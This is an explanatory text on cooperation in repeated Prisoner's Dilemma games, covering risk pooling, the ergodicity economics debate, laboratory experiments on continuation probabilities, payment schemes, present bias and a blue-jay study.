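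In *Coordination without communication*, Milburn and Ringsmuth (2026) say that these pooling models describe coordination, not cooperation in the strict sense, because there is no basic conflict between individual and group. Players who care only about long-run growth face no such conflict, but a player with $150 who has to give up $45 does if the game may end soon.

There is little laboratory evidence that people cooperate in order to share risk. In Vesely and Wengström's experiment, reported in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, adding risk prevented the usual decline in cooperation whether the participants' risks were independent or correlated. If they had been cooperating to share risk, independent risks should have had more effect.

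### Unequal partners and networks

Players also differ in skill and in how much risk they face. By Peters and Adamou's formula, a player with average growth μ₁ and volatility σ₁ gains in the long run by pooling with a second player if

μ₁ − 3σ₁²/4 < μ₂ − σ₂²/4.

With μ₁ = 5 percent and both volatilities at 40 percent, Tanya gains by pooling with anyone whose average growth is above −3 percent, because the reduction in risk can make up for average growth up to 8 points below hers.

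In larger populations, people usually share with only some of the others. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis of pooling to networks. If all members are alike, sharing is stable in any connected network, although the shape of the network affects how fast their wealth grows.

A second paper, *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues, 2019), drops the assumption that members are alike. It considers a group of 12 in which some members' wealth grows so fast on its own that they never contribute, but they still take a share of the pool. With the paper's values (μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.3), the formula gives these growth rates for the members who do contribute.

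| Free-riders in the group of 12 | Growth rate of the sharers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.24 |

A player who shares with nobody grows at 0.35, so the group can tolerate one free-rider but not two.

A defector's position also matters. In another of their examples, two pairs of players are connected only through a fifth, who belongs to both pools. If the fifth player stops sharing, the pairs separate and their wealth grows at different rates, until one pair's wealth is negligible next to the other's. Stojkoski and colleagues compared four kinds of random network, and the one in which every player had the same number of links held up best against defectors.

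Insurance avoids the temptation to keep one's winnings, because the parties agree on terms before they know the outcome. Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, simulated 4,096 agents on a grid. At each step, one agent faced an even chance of gaining 140 percent or losing 60 percent of its wealth, and could pay one of its four neighbours a fee to take over the gamble. The two signed a contract if it raised both their expected growth rates. All the agents did better than they would have without insurance, but lasting clusters of rich and poor neighbours formed. The simulated agents always honour their contracts, an assumption Tanya and Cinque can't make.

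### Whether growth is the right goal

All these arguments for pooling depend on judging choices by something other than expected wealth. Expected wealth grows at 5 percent a round with or without pooling, so players who maximise it gain nothing by pooling and will refuse to share whenever they win.

Peters and Gell-Mann think expected wealth is usually the wrong standard for an individual, because it averages over every possible history and a person lives through only one. A process is *ergodic* if the average over possible outcomes equals the average over time. Wealth in the coin toss isn't ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is. They therefore propose that people maximise the growth of their wealth over time. This means maximising the expected change in the logarithm of wealth when gains multiply, and the expected change in dollars when gains add. This approach is known as *ergodicity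 economics*.

Economists reply that they already have a theory for this. In expected utility theory, a person who dislikes risk has a utility function that rises more and more slowly with wealth, and the logarithm is one such function among many. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches for an investor who divides money between a risky and a safe asset. The best share for the risky asset is

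(μ − r)/(γσ²),

where r is the safe return and γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Maximising growth gives the same formula with γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. If the risky asset returns 4 points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20 percent, an investor with γ = 1 puts everything into it and one with γ = 4 puts in a quarter. On this view, telling both to maximise growth just ignores how the second one feels about risk. Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson made a similar objection in 1974.

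Toda concedes that this won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility theory, and so also objects that the growth approach has produced few testable predictions. For example, it gives no rule for how someone with a changing income should divide money between spending and saving over three periods of life.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, deny that expected utility assumes anything about averages over time or parallel worlds. It ranks probability distributions, even for a choice made only once. They also give an example in which a higher average growth rate looks like the wrong goal. You start with $10,000 and play three rounds. Process A divides your wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving you with less than a cent. Process B multiplies your wealth by 10 each round, but with a one in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros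 instead. B has the lower average growth rate because the logarithm of the rare disaster is so extreme. But B gives you a better than 99.9 percent chance of ending with $10 million, and practically everyone would choose it.

The example is effective because it has only three rounds. Over a million rounds, the disaster would almost certainly happen and B would be a terrible choice. Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that their method offers little insight into gambles that nobody repeats, though they regard such gambles as unusual. The example therefore counts against maximising growth as a general rule, but less against maximising it over a long series of similar bets.

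Critics charge that Peters and Gell-Mann have merely assumed logarithmic utility. They reply that the logarithm comes from the way wealth changes, not from anyone's psychology. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) develops this reply by matching utility functions to wealth dynamics, with linear utility for gains that add and logarithmic utility for gains that multiply. Both sides therefore accept that the calculations can agree, but they disagree about what the utility function represents.

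Matthew Ford and John Kay later argued that the growth approach evades the problem of uncertainty, because it applies only after so many rounds that luck has averaged out. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) answered that considerable uncertainty remains in the situations where they use the approach. They added that laboratory experiments have found cases where its predictions differ from those of expected utility.

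Doctor and colleagues had already questioned one of these experiments, by Meder and others, in which people seemed to avoid risk more when gains multiplied their wealth than when gains added to it. Participants made 312 choices under each condition, but only ten of them, picked at random, determined the payment. Doctor and colleagues argue that a proper test would have to consider that final payment, not treat each choice as if it were paid out immediately. They add that compounding is harder to work out, which could make people more cautious whatever their utility function is.

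The dispute affects when Tanya should share her winnings. The table shows how likely the game must be to continue before she should hand over $45 after a win, for different degrees of risk aversion. It assumes that both players stake everything and that a refusal ends the pooling for good.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Utility of final wealth w | Lowest continuation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | w | None is high enough |
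| 0.5 | √w | 0.93 |
| 1 | ln w | 0.88 |
| 2 | −1/w | 0.71 |

If growth is the right standard for every player who faces this coin, the threshold is 0.88 for all of them. If expected utility theory is right, what Tanya should do depends on how much she dislikes risk, and she can't tell whether Cinque will share until she knows how much he dislikes it.

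## Experiments that change the weight of the future

In most of these games, whether Tanya should cooperate depends on how much weight later rounds carry. Experimenters usually change that weight by varying the continuation probability p.

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ran the first such experiment in 1978. When they raised p, the probability of another round, from about 0.1 to about 0.9, first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 percent. In their second experiment, in 1983, cooperation was highest at p = 0.5. But their participants were really playing against the experimenters, and played only one game at each value of p.

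### Random endings and fixed lengths

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) had 390 UCLA students play the prisoner's dilemma. They played up to ten games under each condition, each against a new opponent. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued, with a continuation probability p of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths that these probabilities produce. If people cooperate more only because they expect to play longer, the two kinds of session should produce similar rates of cooperation.

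The table shows how many cooperated, leaving out the first three games under each condition.

| Average length | Random ending, round 1 | Fixed length, round 1 | Fixed length, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 31% | 13% | 7% |
| 4 rounds | 46% | 35% | 11% |

A third of players cooperated at the start of a four-round game, so length does matter. But players cooperated more when no round was known to be the last. In the fourth round, 35 percent cooperated if the game might continue, compared with 11 percent if they knew it was ending.

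Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, chosen so that p = 0.5 falls between their thresholds. At that p, one set allows steady cooperation in equilibrium but not turn-taking, and the other allows turn-taking but not steady cooperation.

| T, R, P, S | Grim-trigger threshold | Turn-taking threshold | Both cooperated | Only one cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 75, 45, 10 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 19% | 26% |
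| 100, 65, 35, 10 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 3% | 29% |

Mutual cooperation was six times as common where it could be an equilibrium. The difference in one-sided cooperation was not statistically significant, although players could have decided whose turn it was by using the random number shown on a screen at the front of the room, which changed every ten seconds. Turn-taking may be hard to arrange without communicating. Equally patient pairs in the experiment by Agranov and colleagues took turns very often, but they were playing a different game and could chat first.

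### What experience changes

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, depending on how many games they had already played.

| | p = 0.105 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
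| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In the first game, a higher continuation probability raises cooperation by about 13 percentage points, much as Roth and Murnighan found. By the fifteenth game it raises cooperation by 61 points, because people have learned to defect in short games and cooperate in long ones.

What they learn depends partly on luck. People were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous opponent had done so, even though they were usually facing somebody else. They also cooperated more after a game that happened to last a long time. This isn't because they misunderstand the odds. When Dal Bó asked people how long games would last on average at p = 1/2 and p = 3/4, their mean guesses were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds, close to the correct answers of 2 and 4.

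Players whose early games happen to run long cooperate more in later games. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, reanalysed 103 of the pooled sessions. In sessions where more than two thirds of the early games had reached at least the median length for their p, about 46 percent of players cooperated at the start of later games, compared with 32 percent in the other sessions. Everyone in a session usually faces the same sequence of game lengths, so an experimenter who runs only a few sessions can easily mistake the effect of a run of long games for the effect of a treatment.

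### A stricter threshold for cooperation

In the pooled data, 14 percent of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game if p was below the grim-trigger threshold, and 49 percent did if it was above. So the threshold matters, but in some games nearly everyone defected even when p was above it. One of these games is equivalent to the standard one with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, except that S is −15 instead of 0. The threshold of (T − R)/(T − P) is still 0.5, since it doesn't depend on S, but very few people cooperated at p = 0.75.

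That is hardly surprising, because Tanya can rarely be certain that Cinque will play grim trigger. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, and that she is choosing between the same two strategies. If he plays grim trigger, she gains

[δ(T − P) − (T − R)]/(1 − δ)

by playing it too. If he always defects, she loses P − S in the first round. At even odds, grim trigger is the better choice when the gain is at least as large as the loss:

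δ(T − P) − (T − R) ≥ (1 − δ)(P − S).

Collecting the δ terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.6. This agrees with the earlier table, where a player with δ = 0.6 had to be 50 percent sure of meeting a cooperator. Game theorists call cooperation *risk dominant* when δ is above this threshold, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's work on choosing between equilibria.

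| S | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| −15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A lower S makes tit for tat's retaliation harsher, so it deters less patient players from alternating against it (the minimum δ for that falls from 2/3 at S = 0 to 1/3 at S = −3). But a player also loses more in finding out that the other is a defector, and in the experiments this effect seems to matter more.

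Looking at only two strategies is a reasonable simplification. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that always-defect, grim trigger and tit for tat account for most of the strategies people used in 15 of 17 treatments. Tit for tat earns the same as grim trigger against each of the three, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the threshold.

Risk dominance predicts behaviour somewhat better than the original threshold. In the fifteenth game, 63 percent cooperated when cooperation was risk dominant and 20 percent when it wasn't. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games.

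Even so, passing the stricter test doesn't guarantee much cooperation. Dal Bó's two sets of payoffs both have a risk-dominance threshold of 2/3, and at p = 3/4 both players defected in nearly half of all rounds. Cooperation also depends on how far p is above the threshold. It is risk dominant in both of the following games, which have p = 0.875 and are rescaled so that R = 3 and P = 1. With T = 3.67 and S = 0.33, Tanya should play grim trigger if she thinks there is at least a 5 percent chance that Cinque will, and 86 percent of participants cooperated. With T = 4 and S = −6, she should play it only if she thinks the chance is at least 35 percent, and only about a third of participants cooperated.

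### Robots known to play grim trigger

If doubt about the opponent explains the defections, removing that doubt should end them. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, that they were playing a computer programmed to use grim trigger. The screen showed the computer's next move before the student chose. The students had no human opponent to feel generous towards, and only had to work out whether p was above the threshold of 0.5.

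Each student played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities. Two of the six were above 0.5, so the best policy was to always cooperate in eight games and always defect in the other 16. Mutual cooperation earned 75 points a round, mutual defection 30, and defecting alone 120. At a continuation probability of 0.7, always cooperating was worth 250 points on average and always defecting 190. At 0.1, they were worth 83 and 123.

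First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at p = 0.1 to 76 percent at p = 0.7, a much steeper response than people usually show when they play each other. Doubt about the opponent therefore seems to explain part of the puzzle. But students still defected in nearly a quarter of first rounds at p = 0.7. Over the whole experiment they cooperated in 48 percent of first rounds, when the best policy was to cooperate in a third, and only two of the 100 students followed that policy throughout.

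Two kinds of mistake stood out. Just over half of the students cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which loses points and can't make the computer cooperate again. Others started by cooperating and defected later, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last, which Duffy and colleagues call "sniping". As we saw, waiting to defect doesn't help when p is constant.

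Students who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning were less likely to cooperate after defecting, but more likely to snipe. Among low scorers, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more. Patience should have been irrelevant, since everyone received the money at the end of the session. Some people seem to have relied on their general attitude to waiting when they found p hard to use.

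These results make it harder to infer motives from behaviour in ordinary experiments. Someone who defects after 3 rounds of mutual cooperation may have stopped trusting the other player, or may be sniping. Some of the cooperation below the threshold also occurs against a machine, though it looks like kindness when both players are people.

### Random endings and shrinking payoffs

People might not treat a continuation probability of 0.75 and a discount factor of 0.75 alike. Fréchette and Yuksel compared four ways of producing the same δ, with 192 students at New York University:

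- *Random ending.* The game continues after each round with probability 0.75.
- *Random ending in blocks.* The odds are the same, but players choose moves for four rounds before they learn whether the game has already ended. Rounds after the end don't count.
- *Shrinking, then random.* Players are certain to play four rounds, with payoffs that fall by a quarter each time. After that the payoffs stay constant and the game ends at random.
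- *Shrinking, then a final choice.* After four shrinking rounds, players make one last choice, between the totals that grim trigger and always-defect would earn from there on.

Everyone first played 12 games with T = 48, R = 40, P = 20 and S = 12, where the grim-trigger threshold is 0.29. They then played six games with R reduced to 24, which raises the threshold to 0.86. The table shows first-round cooperation.

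| Method | R = 40 | R = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ending | 75% | 20% |
| Random ending in blocks | 61% | 18% |
| Shrinking, then random | 53% | 25% |
| Shrinking, then a final choice | 68% | 18% |

With every method, people cooperated far more when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium. But the difference ranged from 27 to 55 percentage points, so δ alone doesn't determine how people play.

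The block method also produced less cooperation than the ordinary random ending, even though it doesn't shrink payoffs, so the gap between 75 and 53 percent may not arise because people mind smaller payoffs more than an uncertain future. In both the block method and the third method, everyone plays at least four rounds. Fréchette and Yuksel estimate that, at the same δ, people who expect a longer interaction are more likely to always defect and less likely to use grim trigger.

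The fourth method failed because experienced players didn't use the last choice to deter defection. That choice has two equilibria, a good one and a bad one, so players could have threatened to pick the bad one after any defection. Under the other three methods, experienced players were 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round 5 if both players had cooperated in round 1 than if the partner had defected. Under the fourth method, the difference was only 3 points. Cooperation fell over the first four rounds, as it does in games with a known end, and then jumped in the last choice regardless of what had happened before.

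### How the payment rule changes the game

An experimenter also has to decide which rounds to pay for, and this choice can change the game unnoticed. Most experiments pay the total earnings from every round, which reproduces the discounted sum only for a risk-neutral player. When we took the square root of Tanya's total earnings as her utility, she needed a continuation probability of about 0.57 instead of 0.5 for cooperation to be rational.

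Paying only for the last round avoids this. Round 1 is the last with probability 1 − p, round 2 with probability (1 − p)p, round 3 with probability (1 − p)p², and so on. If u(x) is the utility of receiving x, Tanya's expected utility is

(1 − p)[u(x₁) + pu(x₂) + p²u(x₃) + …].

This is the usual discounted sum multiplied by a constant, whatever u is. If u is the square root, her threshold is 0.41, the figure we found by taking the square root of each round's payoff. So the same person, playing for the same dollars with the same dice, has a threshold of 0.57 or 0.41 depending on which rounds the experimenter pays for.

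Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, prove that paying only for the last round is the one scheme that reproduces the intended preferences for every such utility function. Few experimenters use it. In a survey they cite of experiments in leading journals, 56 percent paid for all rounds and 37.5 percent paid for one or more rounds picked at random.

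Picking a round at random favours early rounds, because later rounds can be picked only if the game gets that far. Round 1 is certain to be picked if the game ends after one round, has a one in two chance if it ends after two, and a one in three chance if it ends after three. At p = 0.75, the weights are as follows.

| Round | Last-round payment | Random-round payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 46% |
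| 2 | 19% | 21% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 11% | 7% |
| All later rounds | 32% | 14% |

With the standard payoffs, Tanya should cooperate with a grim-trigger player in round 1 only if the later rounds together weigh at least as much as round 1. Under random-round payment, this requires p to be at least about 0.72, instead of 0.5.

Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, describe this as a bias towards the present and report experimental evidence for it. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, participants in that experiment behaved much the same whether they received money for every round or only for the last. Risk aversion therefore seems to matter little at laboratory stakes, and the practical advice is mainly to avoid paying for a random round. (Picking one whole game at random is harmless, because it doesn't favour any round within the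 game.)

### Waiting weeks for the money

None of these designs tests impatience, because participants collect all their money when the session ends. This may be why researchers found no relationship between people's measured patience and their behaviour in such games.

To test impatience directly, Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, had students make all their choices in one session but paid them for each round separately. One group received its payments a week apart and another a month apart. Kim also paid a third group monthly but delayed its first payment by a month, because many people give extra weight to money they can have at once.

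We can work out what this *present bias* does to the grim-trigger threshold. If β is the extra factor by which Phelps and Pollak's model reduces the weight of all later rounds, those rounds have a combined weight of βδ/(1 − δ) for Tanya. Defecting gains her T − R now and loses her R − P in each of them, so cooperating is at least as good when

βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1 and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + β).

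| β | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 |

If the first payment also lies in the future, β multiplies the gain as well as the losses, so it cancels and the threshold returns to 0.5. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith show in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences* that in other games with present-biased players, a higher β or δ doesn't always make more payoffs possible in equilibrium. This doesn't happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its one-round equilibrium is also the harshest punishment.

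Kim's dissertation, *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics* (2017), gives detailed results from an earlier version of the experiment. In that version, 226 students at Brown University each played 20 games with payoffs of $5, $4, $2 and $1 and a continuation probability of 0.75. Kim picked one of the games and paid for all of its rounds. The table shows first-round cooperation.

| Payment | First game | Last game | All games |
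|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, starting today | 67% | 84% | 83% |
| Monthly, starting today | 74% | 68% | 71% |
| Monthly, starting in a month | 79% | 90% | 83% |

Both differences went in the predicted direction once people had some experience. Paying people monthly instead of weekly reduced cooperation, and removing the immediate payment restored it. Each treatment used the same four sequences of game lengths, so chance differences in game length can't explain the result. When Kim counted every round instead of only the first, removing the immediate payment still had a clear effect, but the difference between weekly and monthly payment was no longer statistically significant.

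The size of the effects is harder to explain. Kim measured the students' patience separately and found average discount factors of 0.90 for a week and 0.87 for a month. Multiplying these by the continuation probability gives 0.68 and 0.65, both well above this game's grim-trigger threshold of 0.33, so the average student should have been willing to cooperate with a grim-trigger player under either schedule. By the risk-dominance reasoning, that student would need to be 24 percent sure of meeting such a player to cooperate with weekly payments, and 26 percent sure with monthly payments. That difference seems too small to explain a 12-point change in cooperation.

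Present bias was also too weak, on average, to make defection worthwhile. With monthly payments, a student certain of facing a grim-trigger player would have needed a β below about 0.26 to gain from defecting, or below 0.53 if the student thought the odds of facing one were even. The average measured β was close to 1. About a third of the students showed some present bias, but about a quarter showed the opposite.

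Kim suggests that the payment schedule may also change what people believe about each other. A student who expects others to be tempted by immediate money has more reason to defect, and once students defect often enough, everyone learns to expect it. This would explain why the differences grew with experience and why measured patience poorly predicted which students cooperated.

In a second study in the dissertation, people played a single game over several weeks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They made one choice a week and received that week's earnings before making the next one. Of the 1,355 people who signed up, about 15 percent dropped out before the first round. Kim offered a $3 bonus for staying to the end and found a new partner for anyone whose partner left.

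Cooperation was high, at 78 percent in the first week and 71 percent overall. People with more present bias cooperated somewhat less. Kim estimates that cooperation over all weeks was about 4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 decrease in β. The discount factor δ made no detectable difference.

The payoffs may explain why. They were 50, 48, 25 and 12 cents, so defecting against a cooperator gained only 2 cents, and the grim-trigger threshold was a discount factor of 0.08. Practically everyone was patient enough to meet it, so differences in patience hardly affected whether cooperation was rational. Less patient people were also more likely to leave the study, which removed some of the variation in patience. But with such a low threshold, present bias shouldn't have mattered either, at least for players who trusted their partners. The link between β and cooperation is therefore evidence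 of a tendency, not evidence that present bias put people below the threshold.

In one session, Kim also asked participants in week 1 what they would do in week 2 after each possible outcome. Almost everyone who then experienced mutual cooperation had planned to continue it. Some defected in week 2 anyway, mostly people whose choices about money had also changed as the dates approached. Tanya had the same problem when she hoped at night that she would cooperate the next day, but preferred to defect in the morning.

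### Blue jays

Experimenters can control when animals eat. In *Discounting and reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002) tested captive blue jays, which, like many animals, strongly prefer food now to food later. Animals in earlier experiments had usually stopped cooperating in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, and one suspected reason was that they gave later rounds too little weight.

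The experiment weakened discounting by making the jays wait for their food. In one condition, a jay could eat after each round. In the other, the food piled up in view over several rounds before the jay could reach it, so defecting no longer brought an earlier meal. Unlike the tokens in the experiment by Gächter and colleagues, the pile didn't raise the stakes of later rounds. The jay's opponent either played tit for tat or always defected.

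| | Opponent plays tit for tat | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Food after each round | Cooperation declined | Cooperation declined |
| Food accumulates | Cooperation stayed high | Cooperation declined |

As the theory predicts, cooperation lasted only when the food accumulated and the opponent reciprocated.

The accumulating food resembles the usual arrangement for human participants, who can't spend anything until the session ends. The jays that ate after every round were closer to the people in Kim's online study, though their delays were far shorter than a week. But nobody could tell the birds what strategy they faced or how long the game would last, so they had to learn from the food. Letting it accumulate may have helped them by showing the results of several rounds together, and we can't separate that effect from a change in how much they valued the future using this experiment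 alone.
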